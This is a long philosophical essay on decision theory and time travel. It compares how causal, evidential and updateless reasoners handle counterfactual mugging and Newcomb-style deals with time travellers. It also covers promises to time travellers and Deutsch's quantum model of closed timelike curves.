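The time traveller could hide the coin until you have answered. You would then be paying $100 for an even chance of $10,000, which is a good bet under all three decision theories. Or he could tell you that the coin landed tails even when it landed heads. You would then be in much the same position as the copy in Omega's simulation, unable to tell which side had really come up, and paying would again be worth $4,900 on average. But lying about the coin would break Nesov's stipulation that the predictor is honest.

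A visitor can also treat your acts as evidence of your character. If he knows that you have paid every time a coin landed tails, then when it lands heads he can infer that you would have paid this time too. This is an ordinary inference from an unusually long record, which includes acts you have not yet performed. The accuracy threshold of 50.5% applies to him as it does to Omega. Suppose today's coin lands heads and he decides whether to reward you by checking whether you pay when the coin lands tails next month. If you do, your payment is part of the reason you were rewarded today, and both happen in the same history, so the deal no longer depends on the coin.

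### Money today for a payment next week

Here is the simplest version, constructed for this discussion. Next week the visitor will ask you for $100. He gives you $10,000 today if and only if he has seen you pay next week. A person whose policy is to pay ends with $9,900, and a person whose policy is to refuse ends with nothing. (The policy here is to pay whether or not the money came. Someone who would pay only after receiving it might get nothing, because a history with no gift and no payment is as consistent as a history with both.)

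If the visitor is sometimes wrong, the same threshold of 50.5% applies. With 99% accuracy, payers average $9,800 and refusers $100.

This case has the same structure as the transparent boxes problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone who refuses to pay Nesov's Omega can therefore consistently pay the visitor, because the person who pays is also the one who has the money.

An updateless reasoner pays, because paying is the better policy and receiving the money doesn't lead her to reconsider. An evidential reasoner also wants to pay while the gift is in a sealed envelope, since paying is then good evidence that the envelope is full. Once she has opened it and found the money, she compares $9,900 with $10,000 and refuses. She does so if she thinks the visitor might be even slightly fallible, because she then gives some probability to a history where she has the money and refuses, which leaves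 her $100 richer than paying. If she is certain that he is infallible, she gives that history no probability, and the evidential formula leaves the value of refusing undefined.

This assumes that she is sure the notes in her hand are genuine. Suppose instead that she trusts the visitor completely but is slightly less sure of the notes. Refusing would then be evidence that they are counterfeit, since he would not have given real money to someone he had seen refuse. If g is the probability that the notes are genuine given that she refuses, refusing is worth g × $10,000, and she should refuse only if g is above 99%. An evidential reasoner who doubts the notes more than she doubts the visitor therefore pays.

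### Whether a causal reasoner pays

A causal reasoner's choice depends on what she thinks would have been different if she had refused. She might reason that she received the money last week and will keep it whatever she does now, so refusing saves her $100. Or she might reason that the visitor gave her the money because he had seen her pay, so if she refused, he would have seen her refuse and she would never have received it. In that case, paying gains her $9,900 and refusing gains her nothing.

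Causal reasoners usually hold the past fixed, which is safe without time travel because effects come after their causes. A time traveller's acts, however, can have effects in the past. Suppose a woman is about to travel back to this morning and is deciding whether to pack an umbrella. Whether she was dry this morning depends on what she decides, so it would be odd for her to leave the umbrella behind because the morning is over. If the reason for holding the past fixed was that our acts don't affect it, that reason doesn't apply to the parts of the past that our acts do affect.

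Gallow's version of causal decision theory supports this answer. He holds that when you ask what would happen if you chose differently, you should keep fixed the facts that are causally independent of your choice. *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, which also defends a causal theory, evaluates an option by considering possible worlds that match the actual one in the facts your decision doesn't affect. The visitor's gift depends causally on your choice, so neither rule holds it fixed.

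One of Gallow's examples shows why the direction of causation matters. Two presents are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you have a decorative sticker to put on one of them. An oracle tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy. An evidential reasoner who wants the toy puts the sticker on her own present. Gallow's causal reasoner doesn't care where the sticker goes, because only the oracle saw where it would end up, and Santa packed the presents without regard to it. In the reward-first case, the one who saw your act also filled the envelope, so a causal reasoner has something to gain by paying.

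A report that you will pay is not in itself a reason to do so. Gallow considers a choice between $1 and $100 in which the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100 anyway. As you come to favour the $100, you gain evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you have misremembered what it told you. If you do take the $1, the oracle was right and you chose badly. By the same reasoning, if a visitor gave you nothing and merely announced that you would hand him $100 next week, you should keep your money. (Whether you would be able to is a separate question.)

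The defender of refusing can reply that she knows about the $10,000, and that it is perverse to evaluate an option by imagining that a known fact is false. Reuben Stern has proposed such a rule for foreknowledge, on which you hold fixed what the oracle has told you while you compare your options. Gallow objects that the rule goes wrong in easy cases. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold that fixed, you will be $100 richer whichever you take, so taking $1 seems just as good. But you will be $100 richer only because you take the $100. Someone who holds the visitor's $10,000 fixed while she considers refusing makes a similar mistake, but it is harder to notice because the known fact lies in the past.

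A causal reasoner's verdict is still less firm than an updateless reasoner's if the visitor is fallible. Suppose that his only error is that he occasionally hands out the money without checking. You have the money, and your credence that you will pay is c. If you are going to pay, he almost certainly checked, and refusing would have left you with nothing. If you are going to refuse, he cannot have checked, and paying would only have cost you $100. Applying Gallow's method, and ignoring the small chance that he failed to check a payer, the values are

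Paying: $9,900

Refusing: (1 − c) × $10,000

Paying is better if c is above 1%. A causal reasoner who is almost certain she will refuse can therefore conclude that she is one of the people the visitor didn't check, and that she is right to refuse.

### Foreknowledge of a good outcome

Gallow finds the same instability in a case that David Lewis discussed in letters to Wlodek Rabinowicz in 1982. You are a poor man going into battle tomorrow, and you could spend your life's savings on armour. In Gallow's version, your chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it. An oracle then tells you that you will survive, but not whether you will buy the armour.

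If you are going to buy the armour, it is probably what will save you, so the fact that you will survive doesn't show that you can safely keep your savings. Gallow values your life at 100 and your savings at 10. If b is your credence that you will buy the armour, a causal reasoner values buying it at 90 + 10b and not buying it at 110 − 90b. Buying is better when b is above one fifth, so causal decision theory favours whichever choice you are confident you will make. Gallow thinks the theory is right about what each choice would accomplish but wrong to let its recommendation depend on which choice you expect to make. He thinks you should buy the armour regardless.

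Lewis did not claim to know the answer. Gallow reports that in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) Lewis called decisions with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) quotes his letter at length. In it, he saw excellent reasons on both sides and suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in such a case. He also denied that the appeal of saving one's money was just a leftover of evidential thinking. Lewis was a leading defender of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so one might have expected him to dismiss the case.

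The argument for paying the visitor is stronger than the argument for buying the armour. With luck, someone can survive a battle without armour, so knowing that he will survive doesn't settle whether he bought it. But he could hardly have the visitor's money without paying. A causal reasoner therefore buys the armour only if she is at least 20% confident that she will buy it, whereas 1% confidence that she will pay the visitor is enough for her to pay.

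Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that a causal reasoner must cooperate, even when the prize depends on her choice. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor receives an accurate record, sent from the future, of how many boxes you take. Someone who decides to take both can still get the million by a fluke, such as a last-minute accident that leaves her able to grasp only one box. They argue that a causal reasoner could sensibly choose either way. If she tries for both boxes, she at least hasn't thrown away £1,000 on purpose, and if the million is there, she will get it through some accident.

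Their case for taking both boxes is weak as an argument about money. It compares one box with two while keeping the contents the same, which is legitimate only if the contents don't depend on the choice, and here they do. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) distinguishes two games that people confuse in the original problem. In one, you set the probabilities of your own choices and the predictor sets how its prediction depends on them, so you should take one box. In the other, the predictor sets the probabilities of its predictions and you choose independently of them, so you should take both. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once, and they think Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because its usual statement doesn't specify which one is meant. When the predictor has a record from the future, the player is in the first game, because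 the prediction depends on the choice.

### Influence on the past without time travel

Some philosophers think that you can influence an earlier prediction even when nothing has travelled back in time. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tells a story meant to show that this is physically possible. In the story, the universe is deterministic and obeys classical physics. On your birthday you find two boxes, one holding a cheque for £1,000 and the other apparently empty. According to a note, the second box contains a cheque too small to see, for £1,000,000 if its makers predicted that you would leave the £1,000 behind and for £0 otherwise. You have one minute to decide whether to take the £1,000.

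The makers are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles in your body. They measure those particles precisely enough to calculate your behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets. They write the tiny cheque almost a day before you choose. Thousands of people play over the following months, and all who leave the £1,000 receive the million. The dwarfs can also push your particles about, but the effects take more than 24 hours to become large enough to matter, so the dwarfs never falsify their own predictions.

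Schmidt argues that a player in this world would naturally think of her choice as influencing what the dwarfs had already written. He suggests that if you would leave the £1,000 on the table so that the million would already have been there, then in a simple practical sense you believe you can affect the past. His claim is about how we would describe the situation from inside it, and he accepts that in other senses of causation nothing here is caused backwards.

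Those other senses include the one that matters to most causal reasoners. The dwarfs measure the state of your body, and that state later produces your choice, so the cheque and the choice have a common cause. The same is true of a predictor that models you, and a causal reasoner who takes both boxes from Omega will take both from the dwarfs. With the visitor, a chain of ordinary causes runs from your handing over the $100, through his eyes, his memory and his journey, to his giving you the money, so someone who doubts Schmidt's kind of backward influence can still accept the visitor's. Unlike a visitor, the dwarfs could in principle run Nesov's mugging, because they have the laws and the initial state and could change the state of the coin in their calculation to work out what you would have done on tails.

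Schmidt's kind of influence also seems to stop once you know the result. He borrows Michael Dummett's story of a chief whose young men go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and return for two, and the chief dances for all six days to make them brave. He has reason to keep dancing after the hunt ends because he hasn't heard how it went and, in his experience, the men have been brave when he danced. Once they return and report, he has no reason to continue. Schmidt's player is like the chief before the men return, because she can't read the tiny cheque, but the person holding the visitor's $10,000 already knows the result. If she still has a causal reason to pay, it is because her payment caused the gift through the visitor's journey, and not merely because the two are correlated.

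One can also accept that the past would have been different without accepting any backward influence. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, a post by a defender of taking one box, argues that when we imagine an agent choosing differently in a deterministic world, we must also imagine a different past. Otherwise, we imagine an agent who is built to go left but inexplicably goes right. We change the past when we construct the alternative, and within each alternative causes still come before effects. The post compares this to a student who decides not to study because the result of Friday's exam is already determined. The result is determined partly because her decision to study or not is determined too. The comparison also fits a fixed history. Your deliberation still matters even though the visitor has already seen you pay, because he saw the outcome of that deliberation.

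### The coin the visitor has already seen

A time traveller may know how a coin will land as well as what you will do. In Schwarz's game, you may toss a fair coin, winning $2 if it lands heads and losing $1 if it lands tails. The time traveller tells you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. Whichever option you choose, the other then seems better. If you decide to toss, you can expect to lose $1, whereas you would have lost nothing by not tossing. If you decide not to toss, the traveller's report doesn't cover the toss you never made, which would have had an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, an average gain of 50 cents.

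Schwarz finds that causal decision theorists disagree about this game. Under the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce, which ask what would happen if you tossed, the value of tossing depends on how likely you think you are to do it. If that probability is t, the value is

(1 − t) × $0.50 − t × $1 = $0.50 − $1.50t.

You should toss if t is below one third and refrain if it is above, so you should do whatever you expect not to do. Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory recommends not tossing, because given that you toss, you lose $1. Schwarz thinks Lewis's causal theory gives the same advice. Gallow instead interprets Lewis as weighing outcomes by their objective chances, which would make Lewis's theory recommend bets that the oracle has revealed to be losers.

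It matters a good deal whether the coin will be tossed whatever you decide. In Gallow's example, a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a coin lands heads, and the oracle has told you that it will land tails. The coin will be tossed whether or not you buy the ticket. Gallow compares this to a case from Sidney Morgenbesser, in which you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted. We hold the result fixed because your betting had no effect on it. So a causal reasoner who knows that the coin will land tails should expect to lose $50 on the ticket and shouldn't buy it. Your decision whether to pay Omega also has no effect on how Omega's coin lands, so a causal reasoner who learns in advance that it will land tails has no more reason to pay than one who learns it afterwards.

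Philosophers disagree about whether a coin is still fair once someone has seen it land tails tomorrow. Some, including Jack Spencer, hold that a reliable prophecy of tails raises the objective chance of tails. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50%, although you should be much more confident of tails. Lewis similarly thought that we should ordinarily match our confidence to the known chances, but that news from the future is an exception. If Gallow and Lewis are right, a time traveller can honestly tell you that his coin is fair even when he knows it will land tails.

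### A visitor who chooses his coins

A time traveller in a fixed history can make money without risk. He checks the records of tomorrow's tosses, picks a coin that landed tails, and offers you the usual terms. An ordinary cheat could do something similar after the toss by approaching people only when the coin had landed tails. The time traveller can make his offer before the toss, so he will still collect even if you supply the coin, check its balance and toss it yourself.

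Let s be the chance that a stranger who offers you the deal is a visitor of this kind. Otherwise the stranger is a predictor who takes coins as they come and can model you well enough to pay the right people on heads. A policy of paying loses $100 with the selecting visitor and gains $4,950 on average with the honest predictor, so it is the better policy only while

(1 − s) × $4,950 > s × $100,

which means that s must be below about 0.98. You can therefore be fairly sure that you are dealing with a swindler and still do best to be a payer, because the honest reward is so large. The margin shrinks quickly with the reward. For a payment C and a reward R, the limit is (R − C)/(R + C). If the reward is $1,000 it falls to about 0.82, and if the reward is $200 it falls to one third.

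This objection requires only a being with an obvious motive, while the No-mega objection requires a hypothetical being that rewards refusers. Anyone who could see the future and wanted $100 would have reason to behave this way, whereas an honest predictor gives away $4,950 on average each time it meets a payer. If time travellers exist and someone is offering the game to strangers, it would be reasonable to start with a high value of s.

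A run of tails can further raise the probability that the stranger is a selector. Suppose you start by thinking an honest predictor and a selector equally likely, and the same stranger keeps coming back, each time making the offer before the toss. An honest predictor's coin lands tails half the time and a selector's always does, so each tails doubles the odds that the stranger is a selector. After five tails in a row the probability is 32/33 (about 0.97), and paying is still the better policy. After six it is 64/65 (about 0.985), and refusing the next offer is better. An updateless reasoner can follow the same rule. She doesn't let the latest toss override her plan, but the plan can include stopping after six tails, since such a run is much more common in histories where she is being cheated.

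A statistic about your own bets can reflect the same kind of selection. In an example from Huw Price that Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, God offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 if you correctly bet on heads and £50 if you correctly bet on tails. Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the times you actually bet. By the objective chances, a bet on heads is worth £50 and a bet on tails £25, but by Satan's figures they are worth £1 and £49.50. Price thinks it overwhelmingly plausible that you should bet on tails, and he concludes that causal dependence should be understood in terms of what an evidential reasoner would take into account.

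The case for tails doesn't require such a large revision if someone is choosing the coins. When God offers bets mostly on coins that will land tails, the offer is evidence about the coin, and your bet doesn't influence the coin. A causal reasoner can then bet on tails for the same reason she would refuse Gallow's losing ticket. Price's conclusion has more force if nobody selects the coins and the correlation with your betting has no explanation, but then it is hard to know why you should expect the correlation to continue.

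## Time travel that changes or branches history

A time traveller who finds that the coin landed heads can have already seen what you do on tails if his journey leads to a different course of events, but not if history is fixed. Suppose the coin lands tails and you pay him $100. He then travels back to the hour before the toss, you toss again, and this time the coin lands heads. He can reward you for paying because he saw you do it, whereas Nesov's Omega could only predict it.

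The time traveller's arrival may overwrite the old history from that moment on. Or the old history may continue without him, leaving you $100 poorer, while a new one branches off. Either way, the $10,000 goes to a version of you who hasn't paid anything.

### Running history again

Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012) explains the difference between a changeable history and a fixed one by asking how a computer could simulate each. A changeable history is easy to simulate. The computer saves the state of the universe at every moment, and if someone uses a time machine at 9 p.m. to return to 8 p.m., it loads the state from 8, inserts the traveller and carries on. People inside the simulation see an effect come before its cause, but causes always come first in the computer's own time, which Yudkowsky calls metatime.

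The computer cannot build a fixed history this way, because it would need the state at 9 to work out who arrives at 8, and the state at 8 to work out what happens by 9. It can instead list every possible history and discard those that break the laws. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He adds a rule that one cell takes its state from its own future. A four-by-four grid over three ticks has 2^48 possible histories (about 281 trillion), few enough for a cluster of ordinary computers to check. More than one history can obey the rules. The time-travelling cell may be alive in one and dead in another, and nothing inside either history explains the cell's state.

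Deciding whether to pay is simpler when time travel can change history. The computer runs the history with the payment before the history with the reward, so the payment is an ordinary cause of the reward. A causal reasoner whose visitor paid her a week in advance had to decide whether to treat the money she held as already settled. Here she hasn't received the reward when she decides, because it comes later in metatime.

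### Whether the coin can land differently

Restoring the world to an earlier state doesn't guarantee a new result. If the laws are deterministic, the coin will land tails again unless the time traveller's arrival disturbs it. If the toss is a matter of chance, the likelihood of a new result depends on how one version of history constrains the next. The philosopher Nikk Effingham examines this question in *Exterminous Hypertime* (2021). He supposes that time has a second dimension, hypertime, with a whole history at each point. Someone who travels back in time arrives at an earlier moment in the history at the next point. Effingham claims only that such a world is possible.

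In one of Effingham's cases, an atom has an even chance of decaying within a few milliseconds, and it decays. A time traveller then goes back a few hours, arrives on the other side of the world, and never goes near the atom. Under a law he calls Global Effect, any arrival leaves every later chance event to chance again, so this time the atom may well survive. Under Local Effect, an arrival does this only to events that the traveller influences, so the atom decays as before.

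Under Local Effect, then, a visitor who hid until the coin had landed would see tails every time and never have anyone to reward. To change the result, he would have to influence the toss, perhaps by talking to you first. Under Global Effect he would only have to arrive, but he shouldn't arrive too early. Effingham describes a traveller who spends a few minutes in the Andromeda galaxy in 50,000 BC and comes home to find that nobody she knows ever existed. If somebody else made that trip, the visitor could arrive just before the toss and find that you never existed.

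### What paying is worth

Here is an example constructed for this discussion. The coin lands tails, and the visitor asks you for $100. Whether or not you pay, he then goes back to just before the toss, and you toss afresh. If you paid and the new toss lands heads, he gives the new version of you $10,000. Otherwise he does nothing. If the two histories count equally, paying is worth

−$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,900

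across them, and refusing is worth $0. You may not value them equally. If a dollar in the new history matters to you w times as much as a dollar in your own, paying is better when w × $5,000 > $100, so w must exceed 2%.

The deal improves if the visitor asks again whenever the coin lands tails, and goes back again whenever you pay. The value V of always paying is then

V = −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × V,

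which gives V = $9,800. On average, two versions of you pay and one collects.

If the visitor's journey erases the history he leaves, it seems to erase your $100 loss as well. Paying once is then worth $5,000. If he keeps asking, you are certain to have $10,000 in the one history that remains, and in that history you never paid.

These figures are calculated as though an erased history had never happened. Yudkowsky thinks that dropping a world from the computer's memory amounts to killing everyone in it, and he is surprised that this so rarely comes up in time-travel stories. In the example, the visitor leaves whatever you do, so paying does not cause your world to end. But if the visitor left only when you paid, and Yudkowsky is right, you would be killing everyone in your world for an even chance of $10,000.

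Several commenters under *Causal Universes* were less sure that erasure is so bad. One could not see what is wrong with killing people if slightly different versions replace them immediately, since the ordinary passage of time does much the same. Another replied that if you could have made the new world and kept the old one, destroying the old one is plausibly as bad as destroying it without a replacement. A third suggested that the traveller may only disconnect the old future from his own world. In that case the old history still exists, including your loss.

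The version of the mugging in which Omega demands fifteen murders gives some reason to count what happens in an erased history. If it didn't count, the murders would be harmless because the victims would be alive again before the toss, even though they had gone through their deaths. Losing $100 is trivial by comparison, but you still go without the money for as long as your history lasts.

### Whether the other person is you

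In Nesov's problem, the version of you who would have received $10,000 never exists. When the coin is tossed again, she exists if it lands heads, so the choice is no longer purely counterfactual. She shares your whole life up to the visitor's arrival, but you will never become her. You remain in the history where the coin landed tails, or cease to exist along with it, while she receives the money and has no memory of paying.

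A refuser can therefore say that this person is somebody else. In the comments under Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a blog essay that discusses the mugging, one reader says he cares about his future self because he will one day become that person, but finds it much less compelling to care about a "me" whose experiences he can never reach. He was replying to a doctoral student in neuroscience, who had argued that we identify with our future selves because they will have our memories, which a copy can have too. Another reader proposes that we care about other people to the degree that their minds resemble ours.

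The refuser might say that only continuity of experience matters. The student objects that experience also stops under anaesthesia, and few people stop caring about the patient who will wake up. This makes indifference to the recipient harder to defend as plain self-interest, though it doesn't prove that you must care about her. She is more like you than you will be in ten years, and you need to give her interests only 2% of the weight of your own to justify paying.

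People also disagree about how much it matters if one's own history ends while another version continues. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines that he is a program and that Omega has copied him onto 10,000 memory sticks, which it will destroy in an hour. He doesn't mind which copy he is, because something very like him will survive. Another commenter finds this terrifying, because he would almost certainly be one of the copies with an hour to live. If the visitor's journey erases your history, you are certain to be in the same position as those copies.

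Effingham argues that it is rational to make sacrifices for versions of yourself further along hypertime, because they are stages of you and what you do now affects them. He compares this to leaving a piña colada unfinished to flee a volcano so that you can drink others later. One of his characters is in much the same position as the payer. He stays in 2021 and fires a "retrorifle", whose bullet travels back to 1930 and kills Hitler. The shooter should expect nothing around him to change, but Effingham thinks he should take account of the changed history further along hypertime.

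The argument is weaker for the payer than for someone whose life continues along hypertime. Under Global Effect, the visitor's arrival stops the old history from influencing later events in the usual way. Your payment then reaches the recipient only through the visitor, much as a posted cheque might reach a stranger. The past you share with the recipient is a closer connection, but the refuser can deny that it is enough.

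Even if she is a stranger, you can pay $100 to give her a 50% chance of $10,000. An altruist would find that hard to turn down, but might prefer to spend the $100 on someone who needs it more.

### Charity behind a veil of ignorance

Alexander, who puts God in Omega's place, reads the original mugging as an argument for charity. He imagines a poor man approaching a rich woman. The man explains that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before this decision he had resolved to give to her if he were the rich one, but only if she would have given to him. Someone who pays God might agree to give here too. Alexander thinks this resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He admits that the argument ignores whether the poor man can predict anyone's thoughts, and whether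 he made his resolution before he knew that he was poor.

In *Being John Rawls*, a later satire by Alexander, one character wants to give only to poor people who would have given to us if our positions had been reversed. Ordinary generosity is different, because most donors apply no such test. A person can think that the rich should help the poor without thinking that anyone should pay Omega.

With the re-tossed coin, as with charity, someone real may benefit. But the visitor does the reverse of charity, taking $100 from the unlucky person whose coin landed tails and enriching the lucky one whose coin landed heads. Behind a veil of ignorance, someone who thought she was equally likely to be either person and wanted the most money on average would accept the deal. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would instead make the worst position as good as possible. They would then decline, because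 the worst-off person loses $100 with the deal and nothing without it. The veil argument therefore supports paying only if one person's large gain can make up for another's small loss.

### Nesov's coin and the visitor's

Under Nesov's many-worlds stipulation, payers can't take comfort in another version of themselves collecting the reward. With the re-tossed coin they can, as they could with the quantum coin that some commenters under Nesov's post suggested, which lands both ways in different branches. But the re-tossed coin and the quantum coin differ for a causal reasoner. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on reasons to act as updateless decision theory recommends, includes concern for the other world as one such reason. This concern can give an evidential reasoner a reason to pay, but according to the essay it doesn't work for an orthodox causal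 one. With a quantum coin and an ordinary predictor, paying in one branch causes nothing in the other. The time traveller, however, carries the effect of the payment into the new history, so a causal reasoner who cares about the person there has a reason to pay.

This reason applies to someone who, like Nesov's agent, had no chance to commit before the toss. It doesn't extend to the variant that replaces the coin with a digit of pi, because the visitor would find the same digit however often he went back. According to the essay, it is similarly nonsensical to care about a logically impossible world.

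Once the reward is real, someone who refuses to pay can no longer object that paying benefits nobody, or that the calculation relies on a case already known not to have happened. She can still object that she will never receive the money. If she would pay the visitor but not Omega, her objection to Omega is that the person who would benefit doesn't exist. If she would refuse both, she may only want the money for herself.

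## Whether a promise to a time traveller can be broken

You promise a time traveller that you will pay him $100 next Monday. He says that he has come from the following week, knows you kept your promise, and has brought your reward of $10,000. On Monday his younger self, who has not yet made the journey, comes to collect the $100, but by then you would rather keep it.

This case, constructed for the discussion below, adds a promise and a spoken report to the deal in which the visitor pays first. History is again fixed. Asking whether you can break the promise may mean asking whether a broken promise fits the visitor's story, whether you are able to refuse, or whether you have any reason to, and these questions have different answers. If the visitor's report is true, you pay, so no consistent history contains both the true report and your refusal. But this doesn't show that you are unable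 to refuse, just as having had toast this morning doesn't show that you couldn't have had porridge.

### Which reports can be true

A response rule specifies what you would do for each thing the visitor might report. If he can report only that you paid or that you refused, there are four possible rules.

| Response rule | On hearing "you paid" | On hearing "you refused" | Reports that can be true |
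|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Pay | Pay | "You paid" |
| Never pay | Refuse | Refuse | "You refused" |
| Do as reported | Pay | Refuse | Either |
| Do the opposite | Refuse | Pay | Neither |

A report of what someone will do is true only if she then does it, so a defier, who does the opposite of whatever she hears, can never hear a true report. Defiers are logically possible, but an honest visitor who knows what a defier will do cannot tell her. He could say nothing, but if he brings a gift that goes only to people who pay, she learns as much from receiving it as from being told. If he does say that she paid, either he is wrong or something, such as fainting, will keep her from following her rule.

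Someone who never pays would refuse even after being told that she had paid. So a time traveller can't truthfully tell someone that she kept her promise if she would reliably break it after hearing this. If a time traveller tells you that you kept your promise, and you trust the time traveller completely, you should conclude that you wouldn't reliably break it after hearing this.

The rule of doing as reported allows two consistent histories, one with a payment and a reward and one with neither. In the first, you pay because the visitor says you paid, and he says so because he saw you pay. David Lewis discussed a similar loop in 1976, in which a traveller teaches his younger self how to build a time machine and neither has another source for the instructions. Lewis thought that each part of the loop can be explained but the loop as a whole cannot. He found this strange but possible, since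 almost everyone accepts that some things, such as the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom, have no cause. Wasserman agrees in his review *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (2026), and compares the instructions to a universe with an infinite past, which never started and so needs nothing to start it.

You can avoid leaving the outcome to an unexplained loop by being someone who would pay the visitor even after hearing that you had refused. An honest visitor who knows what you do will never tell you that you refused, because his report would be false. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes leaves the outcome open in the same way, if the predictor goes by what you actually do. The forum post *Counterfactual Strategies* points out that the predictor can consistently give you less money unless you precommit to taking only the large box even when you can see that it is empty.

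The predictor in Drescher's version of the transparent boxes can be right about a defier, because it predicts what she would do on seeing both boxes full. She would take both, so it leaves the large box empty. She then does the opposite of what it seems to expect by taking only the empty box, and gets nothing. This doesn't make the prediction wrong, because it was about what she would have done if the box had been full. The visitor can't make a prediction like this from foresight alone.

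### Deutsch's model

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a model of time travel in which even a defier can meet a visitor and answer him. He requires that whatever travels into the past arrive in the same state in which it leaves, but he allows this state to be a density matrix, a quantum description that can spread probability over several alternatives. *Topological censorship and chronology protection* (2008) writes the condition as

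Tr₂[U(|ψ⟩⟨ψ| ⊗ ρ)U†] = ρ.

Here |ψ⟩ is the state of the system that enters from the ordinary past, ρ is the state of what arrives from the future, and U describes how the two interact. Tr₂ discards the part that carries on into the future, which leaves the state of the part that goes back.

Applying this to the promise takes only ordinary probability. Let p be the probability that the visitor reports a payment. A defier pays exactly when he reports a refusal, so she pays with probability 1 − p. The report he takes back has to match the report he arrives with, which gives

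p = 1 − p,

so p is one half, and the defier keeps her promise half the time. For someone who always pays p is 1, and for someone who never pays it is 0. For someone who does as reported, the condition is p = p, which any probability satisfies.

Deutsch thought of the two halves as separate universes. *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs* (2015) quotes his description of a traveller who may or may not meet her earlier self. In half of the universes she appears although nobody there has set out, and in the other half she sets out and never arrives. *Is Time Travel Too Strange to Be Possible?* (2017) observes that the model connects events in different worlds. Half of the defiers therefore hear that they paid and then refuse, while the other half hear that they refused and then pay. Each visitor tells the truth about the universe he came from, but the defier never hears a true report of what she herself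 will do.

In our case, a defier gains $10,000 in half the universes and loses $100 in the other half. Her average gain is $4,950, the same as the value of paying in Nesov's problem, because in both cases one version of her pays and another collects.

Deutsch's condition also covers people who are less predictable than the four rules assume. Suppose you pay with probability a on hearing that you paid, and with probability b on hearing that you refused. Then

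p = ap + b(1 − p), so p = b/(1 − a + b),

provided that the denominator isn't zero. Since the reward and the payment each occur with probability p, your average gain is $9,900 × p. Someone who pays 99% of the time after a good report and never after a bad one has a p of 0, and gets nothing. If she instead always pays after a bad report, p is about 0.99 and she averages about $9,802. What you would do on hearing that you refused therefore matters a great deal, even if you are almost certain to keep your promise on hearing that you kept it.

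Physicists disagree about what the half-and-half state represents. *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014) notes that its density matrix can also describe one half of an entangled pair, which has no natural division into definite states. In that case we couldn't say that half of the defiers had paid. *Proper and improper density matrices and the consistency of the Deutsch model* (2011) argues that the model is physically inconsistent on a realistic interpretation, because relativity gives no observer-independent way to distinguish the two cases.

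Deutsch's condition also does not determine what happens to any individual traveller. *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* (2026) addresses this with Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions. The paper requires the particle's actual path to be consistent, as well as the density matrix. In the paper's model, the consistent path lies in an improbable branch where the particle tunnels through a barrier, which the paper calls a "banana peel mechanism". If people behaved like this particle, a defier who heard that she had paid would pay through some unlikely accident.

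### Assuming that no paradox occurs

We may be able to reason about such accidents without knowing what causes them. The forum post *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* supposes that time travel is possible and that something prevents paradoxes. We can then ask what becomes more or less likely given that no paradox occurs. The post concludes that projects likely to lead to time machines should go mysteriously wrong, and that projects to prevent them should go mysteriously well.

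The idea might apply to the promise as follows. A stranger tells you that you will pay. Before you think about paradoxes, you are 99% sure that he is a genuine visitor and not an impostor. You have resolved to refuse, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an accident will make you pay anyway. If he is genuine, your refusal would be a contradiction, so you discard that case. The remaining cases are a genuine visitor and an accident, with a weight of 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099, and an impostor, with a weight of 0.01. You should now be about 99% sure that he is an impostor.

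If you were instead 90% likely to keep your promise, the genuine visitor would have a weight of 0.891, and you should be almost 99% sure that he was genuine. The more likely you are to pay, the more you can trust the report.

One commenter objected that the post treats the universe as an agent we might trick or bargain with, and that "time travel is possible" is too vague to reason from. A reply cited Kurt Gödel's solution of general relativity, which is well defined and contains paths into the past. General relativity can't represent a paradox, because it would have to both put a particle at a certain place and time and not put it there. Another commenter insisted that assigning paradoxes zero probability is an assumption, not a theorem, and wondered whether both outcomes might exist in superposition.

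The reply justifies discarding contradictory histories when history is fixed, but it doesn't justify the weights given to the rest. The calculation above scales up the ordinary chance of each remaining history, but a world without paradoxes need not work that way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you will change your mind during the week, and one chance in 10,000 of an accident at the door. Scaling up these chances makes a change of mind about a hundred times likelier than an accident to be the reason you pay. But if events took their normal course until the last moment, and only then avoided the contradiction, 99 out of 100 people in your position would arrive at the door still determined to refuse, and an accident would have to make them pay.

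### Whether you are able to refuse

Lewis's best-known example is Tim, who travels back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim has an excellent rifle, long practice, and an easy target twenty yards away. Yet Grandfather died in his bed in 1957, so Tim will fail. It seems both that Tim can kill Grandfather and that he can't. Lewis explains that saying someone can do something means that the act is compatible with certain facts, and speakers may have different facts in mind. Killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle and training, but not with a wider set that includes Grandfather's survival. Lewis allows us to speak either way, as long as we don't switch between the two and claim to have found a contradiction.

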